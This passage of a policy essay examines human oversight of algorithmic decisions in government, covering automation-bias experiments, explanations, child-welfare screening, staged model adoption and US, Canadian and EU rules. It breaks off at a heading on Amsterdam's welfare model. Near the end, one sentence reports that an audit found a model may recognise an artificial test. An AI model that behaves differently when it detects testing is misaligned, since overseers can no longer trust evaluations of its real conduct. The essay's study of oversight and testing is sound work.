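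Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc looked for automation bias in three experiments in the Netherlands. Participants judged teachers using a prediction of performance that conflicted with other evidence. The researchers told some participants that the prediction came from an algorithm and others that it came from a human expert. The 605 people in the first experiment were no more likely to follow the algorithm than the expert, and the later experiments gave the same result. Another experiment, with 904 people, also varied the teacher's ethnic background. Participants were more willing to accept a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority, whether the prediction came from an algorithm or an expert.

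This selective reliance did not appear among the 1,345 civil servants in the last experiment. That experiment took place soon after a scandal in which the Dutch tax authority had wrongly accused thousands of families of childcare benefit fraud, which may have made officials more careful. The lack of automation bias does not show that officials catch errors, since those who trust an algorithm no more than an expert may still miss the mistakes of both.

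Police officers seem to rely on AI selectively too. In *Just Like I Thought*, Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen gave Dutch officers recommendations from a mock predictive policing system. The officers tended to follow recommendations that matched their professional judgment, and explanations did not increase their trust.

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested whether professionals would correct a biased model. For *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues recruited 1,411 people who worked in human resources or banking in Italy and Germany. Each participant chose between two applicants for a job or a loan 12 times, and earned more if a chosen applicant performed well or repaid more. Of the participants, 460 decided alone, 474 had advice from a model that ignored gender and nationality,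 and 477 had advice from a model that used both and favoured men and Germans. The researchers told those with a model which kind they had, and warned the last group that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

The professionals followed the biased model as often as the fair one. Those who decided without a model's advice favoured women, while those advised by the biased model favoured men. The fair model's advice removed the gender gap but not the bias over nationality. Even when the model rated one applicant clearly higher, participants chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. A biased model can therefore change who gets a job or a loan even when people often reject its advice, so a high rate of overrides does not prove that oversight is working.

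Both groups that used a model saw a LIME-based explanation of how it had graded each characteristic, so the experiment cannot show what difference explanations made. It does show that an explanation and a warning together were not enough to prevent discrimination. In interviews, participants said they would put their employer's interests above their own view of fairness, and they asked for clearer guidance on when to override the model. EU Policy Lab (2025) concludes that human oversight alone cannot prevent discrimination.

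### What changes when people see an explanation

Other experiments compare people who see an explanation with people who don't. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), participants overrode wrong AI advice 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% of the time with them. That difference could easily be due to chance, and the data are compatible with explanations lowering the odds of overriding by as much as 31% or raising them by as much as 20%. Explanations improved participants' overall choices about when to follow the AI by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But the gain came from following correct advice more often, and the paper warns against taking it as evidence that participants could tell good advice from bad.

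An effect like this can help or harm, depending on how good the advice is. Suppose explanations lead officials to follow the model in an extra share $\delta$ of cases, whether its advice is right or wrong, and the advice is right in a share $a$ of cases. The share of correct decisions then changes by

$$\delta a - \delta(1-a) = \delta(2a-1)$$

If $\delta$ is 5% and the advice is right 80% of the time, officials make three more correct decisions per 100 cases. If the advice is right only 30% of the time, as with the lead-inspection model described earlier, they make two fewer. Agencies that use such models to pick cases for investigation therefore have particular reason to worry about explanations that merely persuade.

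*Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) found the same pattern among about 320 people who made predictions from census or student records with an AI's help. Explanations did not significantly change their accuracy, but people who saw a neutral explanation followed the AI more often than those who saw only its prediction. The most persuasive explanations did not increase reliance further, perhaps because participants found them unconvincing. Bell and colleagues' user study, described earlier, likewise found that readable models did not improve performance on average.

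The effect of an explanation depends on its format and on who reads it. In the experiment in *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025), people made a choice, saw an AI's suggestion and could then switch. When the suggestion was wrong and came with a written explanation, people without experience of AI switched to it 73.3% of the time, compared with 36.9% for people with experience. When a wrong suggestion came with a bar chart instead, the experienced group switched 59.0% of the time. An agency would therefore need to test an explanation on its own staff before relying on it.

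Explanations can also distract officials who know their job well. In a field experiment at a public employment service, counsellors used a model to predict which job seekers risked long-term unemployment, and some also saw SHAP explanations. These counsellors made worse decisions when the explanation showed a factor that conflicted with their beliefs, probably because they concentrated on that factor and neglected others.

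Explanations that expose discrimination can change decisions, but people may avoid them. In *Preference for Explainable AI*, participants acted as loan officers and used an AI's predictions to decide on real $10,000 loans. When explanations showed that the AI penalised women or non-White borrowers, participants were more likely to override its most profitable recommendation. But when their bonuses depended on repayment, they asked for the predictions and avoided the explanations. This avoidance faded when the explanations were framed as purely financial, which suggests that people didn't want to know they might be discriminating. An agency that judges caseworkers by how many debts they raise could give them a similar reason to avoid explanations.

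Showing people the evidence may work better than showing them the model's explanation of it. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), 208 online workers checked facts with an AI's help. Those who said they relied on the AI less tended to use the underlying evidence, while those who said they relied on it more tended to use its explanations. This is a correlation, and sceptical people may already prefer to read the evidence.

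### Child-welfare screeners who saw wrong scores

The strongest field evidence that officials can catch a model's mistakes comes from a fault in Allegheny County's child welfare tool. Hotline staff use the tool when deciding which reports of abuse or neglect the county should investigate. After it went into use in August 2016, some database queries wrongly returned zeros, so staff sometimes saw scores that were too high or too low. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) compared the scores staff saw with the scores the model should have produced for 11,802 referrals.

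The tool labelled the highest-risk cases as mandatory investigations, and staff needed a supervisor's approval to close one without investigating. Staff sent 66% of the cases with this label for investigation, but only 57% of those the tool had labelled by mistake.

Staff were better at spotting scores that were too low. Among cases that showed a score between 11 and 15, they sent almost 60% of those that should have scored higher for investigation, and about 30% of the others. The visits that followed suggest that staff had good reasons. Among the investigated families in this range, social workers opened a case for more than half of those whose scores were too low, compared with 15% of the others.

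The staff had no explanation of the score. They had the phone call and the county's records, which still showed the correct information where the tool had read zeros. They also had time to look at those records, and had learned to make these decisions before the tool existed. De-Arteaga and colleagues think these conditions probably helped, but are unsure whether showing staff the model's inputs would have. Staff might have spotted the zeros, or they might have trusted the summary and stopped reading the records.

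These results are encouraging but limited. Staff still sent more than half of the wrongly labelled cases for investigation, compared with about 45% of all referrals. Some of those families may have needed a visit for other reasons, so the figure is not an error rate. The study is also retrospective and observational, so it cannot separate the effect of the records from the effect of staff experience, and staff hired after the tool was introduced might do worse.

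Access to other information may explain why these officials did better than many participants in experiments. Gaudeul and colleagues deliberately gave their models only facts that the professionals could also see. The professionals could disagree with how a model weighed those facts, but they had no other information to check the facts against. Explanations don't provide that information either, because they describe only what the model used.

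### Green's case against oversight rules

Green argues that most people cannot do what oversight rules require of them, and that the rules therefore make matters worse. They reassure politicians and the public that a flawed system is safe because a human makes the final decision. They also let the agency's leaders and suppliers blame that human when something goes wrong.

Detroit's police arrested a man because of a face recognition match that was clearly wrong. The police chief blamed "sloppy" investigative work but had also admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. Austria's employment service praised its algorithm for job seekers as objective and precise, then answered critics by calling it only a second opinion.

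Green also finds a contradiction in oversight, because agencies adopt algorithms that predict better than officials, then ask the same officials to catch the algorithms' mistakes. In the Loomis case, Wisconsin's Supreme Court allowed judges to consider risk scores partly because the score had made no difference to the sentence. But showing judges the scores is pointless if scores are never allowed to change a sentence. Even perfect oversight would not settle whether an agency should use a tool at all, since accurate face recognition can still be a form of surveillance that people reject.

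Green would not remove the human reviewers. Instead, an agency would have to justify an algorithm in writing before using it for high-stakes decisions. Some uses would be banned outright. For the others, the agency would consider how much discretion the decision requires and how trustworthy the algorithm is:

| | Decision needs little discretion | Decision needs much discretion |
|---|---|---|
| **Trustworthy algorithm** | The algorithm mainly decides | People decide, with an algorithm only if research shows that it helps |
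| **Untrustworthy algorithm** | People decide, with an algorithm only if research shows that it helps | People decide alone |

Under Green's proposal, an agency that wants officials to work with an algorithm would test the combination before adopting it, first with ordinary people and then with practitioners. The agency would also have to publish its justification and get approval from the public or an elected body. As an example for cities, Green cites Cambridge, Massachusetts, where departments have needed the city council's approval for surveillance technology since 2018.

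One reply is that agencies can design oversight better. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends that officials

- record their own judgment before they see the model's
- give a reason when they agree with it as well as when they disagree
- have a workload that leaves time to think
- face audits of a sample of their agreements.

Agencies often demand reasons only for overrides, as Allegheny did when it required a supervisor's approval. This makes it easier for officials to agree with the algorithm than to override it. Green accepts that asking officials for a preliminary judgment can improve decisions, but doubts that any design can completely remove automation bias.

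*Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026) proposes that agencies look for officials who approve recommendations faster than anyone could check them, who never override one, or who seem to override at random. That would expose the worst rubber-stamping, but it could miss people like the professionals in Gaudeul's study, who often disagreed with the biased model and still let its bias affect their decisions. A more direct test would put old cases with known errors among an official's practice files and count how many the official catches.

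A now-postponed article of the EU's AI Act requires that overseers be able to stay aware of automation bias. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) points out that it would be hard to prove an overseer was biased when there is no agreed right answer, as in many disputes about fairness. Planted errors avoid this problem for facts, such as a duplicated employer, but not for judgments about who deserves help.

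Oversight may also serve purposes other than accuracy. *Better Together* treats accountability and empathy as parts of fairness. Walsh might reasonably want a person who would listen to her and answer for the decision, even if that person made as many mistakes as the model. That is a good reason to keep a human involved, but it does not make an inaccurate model acceptable.

Green is most persuasive against rules that treat an official's mere presence as a safeguard. The claim that people cannot oversee algorithms is too broad. Green mentions Allegheny's screeners as contrary evidence, and other agencies could provide the conditions they worked in.

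### Trust is different from being able to object

Research on citizens has mostly measured trust. In *Explaining Why the Computer Says No*, Stephan Grimmelikhuijsen asked people to imagine either being refused a visa or being suspected of welfare fraud. The experiments compared two forms of transparency, giving outsiders access to the algorithm and explaining its decision. Explanation raised trust more than access did. FORRT's *Explaining Why the Computer Says No*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, reports that a 2025 replication by Fang and colleagues also found that explanation raised trust but, unlike the original, found that access mattered too.

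Almost any explanation may increase citizens' trust. *Trust in algorithmic recommendations* (2021) describes two experiments on algorithmic recommendations that police give citizens. Explanations greatly increased trust, and the type of explanation made little difference. In the second experiment, with 1,005 people, adding advice on what else they could do had only a small further effect. *Explanations Increase Citizen Trust in Police Algorithmic Recommender Systems* (2025) suggests that people may be responding to the effort the authorities make, whatever the explanation contains.

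If so, higher trust is poor evidence that an explanation has helped anyone. Trust helps people accept a correct decision without a pointless dispute, but it may also stop them from objecting to a wrong one. A courteous paragraph about how carefully the agency reviews its data might have persuaded Walsh to pay $1,900 she did not owe.

An agency could measure contestability directly. Suppose it sends 1,000 debt letters, half with a general explanation and half listing the employers, fortnights and sums involved, and later learns that 50 of the debts in each half were wrong. If 10 of the 50 wrongly charged people who received the general letter got their debt cancelled, and 30 of the 50 who received the detailed letter did, the detailed letter was much better, even if its readers trusted the agency less. The agency should also count unsuccessful appeals, because a letter that alarms everybody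 would increase those too.

### Australia's aged-care and disability assessments

Authority is the condition most obviously missing in Australian aged care. Assessors could not override the result of the Integrated Assessment Tool, which became mandatory in November 2025, even when it classified a person whose health had declined as needing less support than before. By July 2026 the health department had received 834 requests for internal review, iTnews reports.

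| Condition | Walsh's caseworker | Allegheny's screeners | Aged-care assessors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authority | Probably | Yes, with a supervisor's approval for the highest-risk cases | None over the tool's classification |
| Time | Thirty other files that week | Enough to inspect the records | A national queue of about 113,000 people in October 2025 |
| Independent information | None obtained | The phone call and the county's records | Their own assessment of the person |
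| Skill | Not tested | Experience from before the tool | Decades of experience, in some cases |

Review by the Administrative Review Tribunal, which reconsiders many federal decisions, may not solve the problem, because the tribunal generally has the same powers as the official whose decision it reviews. If an assessor wrongly recorded that a person could walk unaided, the tribunal could correct the entry. But if every entry is right and the rules require officials to use the tool's classification, the tribunal may have no more power to replace it than the official did.

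The Senate's bill would require the tool to "support, not replace" assessors' professional judgment. The government has since conceded a narrower change, which covers only results that are "clearly incorrect", according to Kate Chaney MP's *Automated Decision-Making (ADM) Bill 2026* (2026). In October the Ombudsman was still urging a human override.

"Clearly incorrect" is a difficult standard to meet without an explanation. An assessor could easily show that the tool was wrong to place a bedridden person in the lowest category. But if the assessor thinks someone belongs just one level higher than the tool's result, showing that the result is clearly wrong would require knowing which answers produced it and why they counted for so little. The Ombudsman found that public information did not adequately explain this. An explanation could be very useful here because the assessor already has independent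 knowledge of the person and needs an argument that others will accept.

The disability bill would go further than the aged-care tool by letting computer systems make "evaluative determinations", which its explanatory memorandum defines as exercising a discretion, making an evaluative judgment or forming a state of mind. The National Disability Insurance Scheme funds supports that are "reasonable and necessary", and two careful officials can disagree about whether a particular wheelchair or number of therapy hours meets that test. A computer would have to apply a fixed substitute for their judgment. Under Green's scheme, people should make such decisions by default, however accurate the software is.

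Chaney, an independent member of Parliament, introduced a competing bill on 7 September 2026 that would apply across the federal government. Agencies would have to disclose where they automate decisions, have humans oversee high-risk decisions with the power to override them, and give people a right to a fast review. The Medical Republic's *No more Robodebt* (2026) reports that the bill is meant to carry out two recommendations of the Robodebt royal commission, a legal framework for automated decisions and a body to monitor them. National organisations for older people and people with disability have called for similar safeguards. More than 80% of the people Chaney surveyed were uncomfortable with automated government decisions, but they came from one electorate and may have been more concerned than most people.

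Chaney says the government accepted both recommendations but has not yet legislated a framework. It has asked the Attorney-General to develop one that recognises the importance of "fair, accurate and transparent" decisions. It is also reasonably concerned that assessors with full discretion might give different funding to people with the same needs.

A power to override would give assessors authority but not time or skill. It is still more promising in aged care than in Walsh's agency, because aged care assessors have information of their own. The department could address concerns about consistency by having assessors record the classification they think is right before they see the tool's result. If the two differ, a second assessor could decide the case without knowing which classification came from the tool. The department could then see from the records how often the tool and the assessors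 were wrong, and which groups of older people each tended to underrate.

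## Rules for adopting a complex model in stages

The power to override a tool helps only once the tool is in use, and only in the cases an official examines. An agency can learn how a model behaves by testing it before it affects anyone, even if nobody can interpret how it works. Controlled adoption means introducing a model in stages, with tests, limits, monitoring, appeal routes and stopping conditions that the agency sets in advance.

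### Seven steps for Walsh's agency

Suppose Walsh's agency pays 40,000 claimants a month, can investigate 400 of them and has not yet used its model.

| Step | What the agency measures | Who decides | What blocks progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set the purpose and baseline | How well staff choose claims now | Head of the benefit programme, with legal advice | The use is unlawful, or nobody can say what the model should improve |
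| Test on past cases | Overpayments among the 400 top-ranked claims, overall and by group | A reviewer who did not help build the model | No clear gain over current practice or a readable model |
| Run silently | The same results on live claims, and faults in the data | The same reviewer | Live results fall well short of the test, or a data fault remains |
| Pilot with limits | Wrong debts, appeals, and how caseworkers use the scores | A senior official who signs for the risk | More wrong debts than before, or appeals that take too long |
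| Widen its use | The same results in each new office | The same official | A new office does clearly worse than the pilot |
| Monitor | Changes in all these results, and overpayments the model misses | Staff outside the project | A result crosses a limit set in advance |
| Stop | Which past decisions the fault affected | Any of several named officials | No restart until the reviewer has checked the repair |

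Without a baseline, the agency could not tell later whether the model had improved anything. Suppose staff now use experience to choose which claims to investigate, and find overpayments in 140 of every 400 investigations (35%). The agency could test a purpose such as "find more overpayments without sending out more wrong debts" against that figure, but "reduce fraud" is too vague to test.

To test the model on past cases, the agency trains it on claims up to a certain date and checks its predictions on later ones, because in use it will have to predict new cases from old ones. A good result is still weak evidence, since past investigators may have made the same mistakes as the model. If a caseworker mistakenly recorded a duplicated employer as an overpayment, the test will count the model as correct for flagging that claim. Someone therefore has to recheck a sample of the old findings.

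In a silent run, the model scores live claims but caseworkers never see the scores. They work through their own list of 400 claims while the model produces a separate list of 400. The agency would otherwise learn little about the claims that appear only on the model's list, so a small team checks 100 of the model's 400 by phone. If the team finds 12 in which two employers are really one, the agency can repair the tax data before anyone receives a letter. A silent run might also have exposed the faulty database queries in Allegheny County before hotline staff saw the wrong scores.

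A pilot affects real people, so it needs an end date and a limit on how many people it covers. It is the first chance to see how caseworkers use the scores. The agency could choose half of its 400 monthly investigations from the model's list and half from the caseworkers' own. It would need about 170 investigations of each kind to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the success rate from 35% to 50%, so one month would be enough. Detecting a rise to 40% would take nearly 1,500 of each.

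Rare harms are harder to rule out. If a harm occurs in a share $p$ of cases, the chance of seeing none in $n$ cases is $(1-p)^n$. Setting that chance at 5% gives

$$p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

If the model's 200 pilot cases produce no wrong debts, the true rate of wrong debts could still be about 1.5%, which would affect 72 people a year once the model chooses all 4,800 investigations. The agency should therefore widen the model's use office by office and keep measuring the rate.

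The agency must also prepare for having to stop using the model. Caseworkers must still be able to choose claims without it, and the agency must know which decisions to reopen. The Australian Government's *Transparency and explainability*, part of its guidance on assessing AI, recommends keeping records of testing, piloting and monitoring, and a register of who made each important decision about a system and why.

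### Checking the claims that nobody flagged

Checking some unflagged claims at random, as suggested earlier, shows how much the model misses. Suppose the model finds overpayments in 200 of its 400 claims. The agency also checks 300 claims chosen at random from the other 39,600 and finds overpayments in 6. Its estimate of the overpayments it missed is

$$\frac{6}{300} \times 39{,}600 = 792$$

So the model finds about one overpayment in five. This estimate is rough, because a sample of this size is consistent with about 300 to 1,700 missed cases. But repeating the check every month would narrow the range.

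The random checks also keep the model from training only on cases it selected. If it gives self-employed claimants low scores because past investigators rarely looked at them, the agency will investigate none of them. The next version will train on files that contain no self-employed claimants, and the blind spot will persist. A random sample includes some of these claimants regardless of their scores.

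These checks burden the 294 of the 300 people who did nothing wrong. The agency can reduce that burden by comparing records first and contacting a claimant only if something doesn't match.

### What M-25-21 requires

The US government requires its agencies to follow parts of this sequence. OMB's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (M-25-21, April 2025) gave agencies a year to put its safeguards in place. The safeguards apply only to high-impact AI, meaning AI whose output is "a principal basis" for decisions or actions with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on rights or safety.

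Under the memorandum, 15 listed categories of use are presumed to be high-impact when they meet the "principal basis" test. One covers decisions on continued eligibility for benefits and the detection of fraud against government services, so the model that scored Walsh could count as high-impact. An official can still conclude that a listed use is not high-impact, but must tell the agency's Chief AI Officer in writing, and the agency must publish a summary with its justification. The memorandum does not cover systems that only follow rules written by people, so it would not have applied to a system like Robodebt.

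For high-impact AI, agencies must follow seven minimum practices:

- test the system before using it, and plan how to reduce its risks
- complete an impact assessment
- monitor performance and harmful effects
- train the people who operate it
- provide suitable human oversight, with a fail-safe where practicable
- give affected people timely human review and a chance to appeal, "when appropriate"
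- let users and the public give feedback, where appropriate.

The impact assessment must compare the expected benefit with existing agency processes, which in effect sets a baseline. It must also describe the data and the possible harm to people's rights. Someone in the agency who did not work on the system reviews the assessment, and a named official signs to accept the risk.

An agency that has no access to the code, model or data must still test the system. It can send queries to the service and observe the outputs, or give the supplier test cases and get the results back. The first method is usually better because the agency sees each answer for itself. Like the auditor described earlier, the agency could submit invented claims that differ in only one entry, but it would still have to check its own data for errors.

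Running a pilot is one of two ways an agency can avoid the seven practices without changing a system's classification. A pilot is exempt if it is limited in scale and duration, the Chief AI Officer has certified it, people can opt in or out with notice when possible, and the agency applies the practices where practicable. The memorandum sets no maximum length for a pilot. It also allows a pilot before full testing, but full testing ought to come first because a pilot can harm real people.

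The other way is a waiver, which the Chief AI Officer may grant after finding in writing that following a practice would increase risks overall or create "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations". The officer must renew each waiver every year, and the agency must report it to OMB and publish a summary. The officer who decides which systems may skip the safeguards is also responsible for promoting AI in the agency.

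If a high-impact use does not comply, the agency must safely discontinue it. But the memorandum creates no rights for the public, so Walsh could not use it to force an agency to stop using a model.

### No duty to explain a decision

M-25-21 barely mentions explainability. It says agency policies should aim for models that need less data and computing power and are "inherently more explainable, where possible". None of the seven practices requires an agency to explain a decision to the person it affects. Australia's guidance goes further, saying that agencies should be able to explain clearly how AI made or informed a decision, but it is only guidance.

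The Biden administration's version, OMB's March 2024 memo *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* (M-24-10), also created no general duty to explain. It only told agencies to respect any existing duties to explain. But it required them to notify people when the use of AI resulted in an adverse decision about them, such as the denial of a benefit, and to tell them about any right to appeal.

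M-24-10 also required agencies to test for significant differences in performance between demographic groups, and to let people opt out in favour of a human where practicable, except in fraud detection. It treated pilots as the final stage of testing and told agencies to expand new AI features gradually where possible.

In a March 2025 letter to OMB, a coalition led by the ACLU (2025) asked the new administration to keep the notices, but M-25-21's seven practices do not include them. M-25-21 kept the right to appeal, but that right is weaker without the notices. If Walsh had learned that a model flagged her claim, she would have had a reason to ask what data it used.

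### The April 2026 deadline

Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to comply or stop using their high-impact systems. For the article *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*, FedScoop asked 28 of them what they had done.

The Department of Veterans Affairs filled in the compliance entries for its 90 deployed high-impact uses, and retired four others or moved them back to an earlier stage. The Labor Department reported it had paused or discontinued every use that did not meet the requirements. A NASA spokesperson said the agency's one high-impact use had proper safeguards, but NASA's inventory listed monitoring as in development and the independent review as unfinished.

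Other agencies reclassified systems as not high-impact. The Energy Department did this for two Microsoft Copilot products at a national laboratory, and the Environmental Protection Agency did it for a records system. Those decisions may well be right, since office software seldom determines what happens to anyone. Five departments, including Justice and Homeland Security, had neither posted an updated inventory nor replied to FedScoop.

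Homeland Security, which has more than 50 high-impact uses, published its update in July. FedScoop's *Homeland Security's updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026) compares it with the January version. Customs and Border Protection had downgraded a mobile identity tool for travellers without giving a reason, and deleted its earlier risk information. Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) had moved a licence plate tool, in operation since September 2025, back to "pilot" and removed its safeguard entries, all marked "in-progress". The department also disclosed that a translation tool for immigration interviews had been running since June 2025.

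Some changes may have been improvements. Homeland Security reclassified an airport screening tool as high-impact. ICE retired its "Hurricane Score", which since 2019 had rated people from one to five on how likely they were to abscond while their immigration cases were open. Valerie Wirtschafter of Brookings guessed that the score had not helped as ICE intended.

Waivers were rare. The Energy Department had one for a document-search tool at Los Alamos that it did not classify as high-impact. Reclassifying a system is easier than getting a waiver because the agency does not have to renew the reclassification every year.

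### What counts as a principal basis

Whether AI counts as high-impact now depends largely on whether its output is a "principal basis" for a decision. In August 2026 the Office of Personnel Management (OPM) advised agencies that most AI used in hiring is not high-impact, including AI that helps evaluate applicants. According to FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026), OPM reasons that the AI's output is generally not a principal basis if an official independently reviews the supporting data, evaluates the logic and then adopts the result. OPM adds that human oversight alone is not enough, because the official's review must supply the justification for the decision.

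This definition is sensible, and Walsh's agency could have used the score in the same way to open her file. But nobody knows whether officials review independently until somebody tests it, and an agency that assumes they do is excused from the testing that could prove it wrong. The experiments on human oversight described earlier give little support for that assumption. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology points out that a tool that assesses and recommends candidates will probably have a large effect on who gets hired.

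The Small Business Administration made a similar argument about a pilot with Palantir that looks for fraud in pandemic loans. According to FedScoop's *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game* (2026), managers told the agency's inspector general that the pilot was not high-impact, even though the model could flag loans as fraudulent. The inspector general disagreed. The pilot was also missing from the agency's inventory. The agency accepted all six of the inspector general's recommendations, including a better process for identifying high-impact uses.

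Homeland Security reasoned the same way about ELITE, another Palantir tool. FedScoop quotes the department's explanation that the tool's outputs are only standardised address data and not a principal basis for significant decisions. An address can still determine which homes officers visit.

### Canada's levels

Canada avoids this argument by covering any system that makes or supports an administrative decision, whether it uses machine learning or rules. The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* includes systems that give an officer a score, recommendation or summary, even if the officer makes the final decision. It also includes pilots whose outputs contribute to decisions about real clients, but not systems in a test environment. The directive therefore seems to exempt a silent run but cover the pilot that follows.

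The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* sets duties that rise with a system's impact level. Departments answer a questionnaire that assigns each system a level from I to IV. The government amended the directive in June 2025 after a fourth review, according to its *Progress on AI in government*. In the 2023 version, the lowest and highest levels compared as follows.

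| Duty | Level I | Level IV |
|---|---|---|
| Notice before the decision | None | Plain-language notice, with published documentation about the system |
| Explanation | A published explanation of common results | An explanation to the client with any refusal |
| Outside review | None | At least two experts, or publication in a peer-reviewed journal |
| Human involvement | None required | A human makes the final decision |
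| Approval to operate | None | Treasury Board, a committee of ministers |

Level III systems needed approval from the head of the department. The Government of Canada's *Amendments to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2023) also require departments to publish the impact assessment and the findings of the expert review before launch, while outsiders can still object.

If Walsh's agency were Canadian and her case were above the lowest levels, she could therefore expect an explanation as well as a decision. However, departments have an incentive to score their systems low. Older instructions for the questionnaire in the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* even told teams to choose the lowest-scoring option if they did not know an answer, so a department could get a lower score on a question about risk by not finding out the answer.

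The directive also does not bind the Canada Revenue Agency, and it excludes systems that apply clear legal rules without replacing judgment. Robodebt should not have qualified for that exclusion, because no law required averaging a year's income, but officials who believed the method was lawful might have claimed it.

### The EU's assessments and supervised tests

Article 27 of the EU's AI Act requires public bodies, and private ones that provide public services, to assess the effect on fundamental rights before they first use most kinds of high-risk system. They must describe how and how often they will use the system, who it may affect, the specific risks of harm, the human oversight, and what they will do if harm occurs, including how people can complain. They must then notify the national regulator of the results. The article does not require them to measure the risks in a trial. The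 EU has postponed the article, so it will apply to benefits models from 2 December 2027.

The Act provides separately for trials in regulatory sandboxes, where a developer builds and tests a system under a regulator's supervision, following a plan they have agreed. A developer that follows the plan and the regulator's guidance in good faith avoids fines under the Act, but still has to compensate anyone it harms.

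Developers can also test high-risk systems in real conditions outside a sandbox. Under the Act as the EU adopted it in 2024, such a test needs an approved plan and can last up to six months, with one extension of up to six more. Participants must normally give informed consent, and it must be possible to reverse or disregard the system's results. These conditions are much stricter than the American ones for pilots. They suit a tool that helps people apply for benefits, but would be hard to meet for one meant to find hidden income, since people hiding income are unlikely to consent.

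The 2026 amendments made bias testing easier. According to EPR's *European Parliament adopts AI Act Simplification Position*, developers and users may process sensitive data without consent to detect and correct bias. An agency can hardly compare error rates for disabled and non-disabled claimants without knowing who is disabled. However, the European Disability Forum thinks this is one of several changes that weaken people's protection.

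### Rules that slow adoption and exemptions that empty them

OPM argues that failing to use AI may be making federal hiring slower and worse, and that "overly cautious" agencies have treated every hiring tool as high-impact. Delay does cause losses. Suppose the model at Walsh's agency, once corrected, would find 200 overpayments a month where staff find 140. If the average overpayment is $1,900, a three-month silent run would delay the recovery of $342,000 and lead to 180 pointless investigations.

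But the agency knows the model needs correcting only because of the silent run. The team found duplicated employers in 12 of 100 claims, which suggests 48 a month among the 400. Without the run, the agency might have sent 144 false demands in those three months and kept sending them afterward. A test is worth its delay if it has a fair chance of finding a fault like this, so it probably isn't worth it for a tool that schedules meetings.

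The opposite complaint is that agencies can opt out of the rules, and the federal record supports this more than the complaint about delay. Veterans Affairs documented safeguards for 90 uses, so the requirements can evidently be met, though completed entries don't prove that the tests were good. Other agencies removed systems from the rules' coverage by reclassifying them or calling them pilots, sometimes without giving a reason.

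The inventories let journalists and researchers notice that the licence plate tool had gone from deployed to pilot. Nobody outside Homeland Security could have known this without two published versions to compare. That is a benefit of M-25-21, but it came months after the deadline and did not oblige anyone to restore the safeguards.

Exemptions would do less damage if they were harder to grant and expired on their own. A pilot could end automatically after six months unless someone outside the project approved an extension. The rules could also require an agency that downgraded a system to show, with a sample of cases, that officials reach their own conclusions. Neither change would delay a harmless office tool.

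Safeguards might also speed adoption in the long run. The Federation of American Scientists argues, plausibly, that risk assessments, inventories and ways to seek redress strongly influence whether people trust the government's use of AI.

### Language models and agents

The same sequence works for a language model, although the testing is harder. Investigators can eventually establish whether Walsh was overpaid, but a letter to her can be accurate in every sentence and still omit the one fact she could dispute. The agency therefore needs people to grade letters against a checklist, with items such as whether each letter names the employers, fortnights and sums.

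In a silent run, the model would draft letters that nobody sends while caseworkers write their own. Real cases are useful because a model may recognise an artificial test, as the audit of Claude Opus 4.6 found. Reading a random sample of letters that drew no complaint is the equivalent of checking unflagged claims. If the supplier replaces the model, the agency should return to the test on past cases.

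Some uses of language models can also fall outside the rules. A model that only drafts Walsh's letter is probably not high-impact under M-25-21, because the draft is not the basis for the debt. Canada's directive covers a model that summarises a claimant's file for an officer, but not a chatbot that only directs people to government websites. New York's MyCity chatbot gave legal advice but made no decision about anyone, so the directive might not cover a Canadian version either.

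Unlike a model that only drafts text, an agent could look up Walsh's tax record, amend her file, send a letter and start collecting the debt. Small error rates add up over many steps. If an agent gets each of 30 steps right 99% of the time and nobody catches its mistakes, only about 74% of cases will finish without an error.

An agency can therefore widen an agent's permissions in stages, as well as the number of cases it handles. It might let the agent

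- read records and log what it would have done
- prepare changes for an official to approve
- make reversible changes, up to a daily limit.

Demands for money and cuts in payments would still need an official's decision, based on facts the official has checked.

Staff shortages make it harder to keep a human involved. Will (2026), in *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts*, reports that Rudolf Rojas, a security lead at the US Department of Agriculture, no longer thinks the government has the resources to do so. Rojas would give agents "minimal privileges, minimal role", and let them run without a person only on well-analysed, isolated networks with continuous monitoring. Ajay Phogat, an adviser at Customs and Border Protection, favours keeping humans involved and compares using AI to giving a gun to a child, where the adult remains responsible for the consequences.

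Rojas's controls protect well against an agent that attackers have hijacked or that accesses systems it shouldn't. They would not catch an agent that stays within its permissions and sends Walsh a bill for money she doesn't owe, because on the network that bill looks like any other. For high-impact uses, M-25-21 still requires suitable human oversight, and an agency that could not provide it would need a waiver or have to stop that use.

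An agency can cancel an agent's access in a minute, but by then the agent may have changed hundreds of records. To undo those changes, the agency needs a log of every action the agent took and what each record contained before.

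## Amsterdam's welfare model, from design to withdrawal

Between 2019 and 2023, Amsterdam built a welfare model that people could read, tried it without consequences for applicants, used it on live applications for a few months and then dropped it. The model, Smart Check (*Slimme Check* in Dutch), is therefore a test of both choosing a readable model and adopting it in stages.

A caseworker in Amsterdam checks each welfare application and can pass it to investigators, who may ask for bank records, summon the applicant or turn up at their home. More than half of these investigations find nothing wrong, according to Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), reported jointly by MIT Technology Review, the newspaper Trouw and the newsroom Lighthouse Reports. The city wanted its model, Smart Check, to take over the first check so that investigators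 would visit fewer people and find mistakes more often. It projected savings of €2.4 million a year.

### Inputs, threshold and training data

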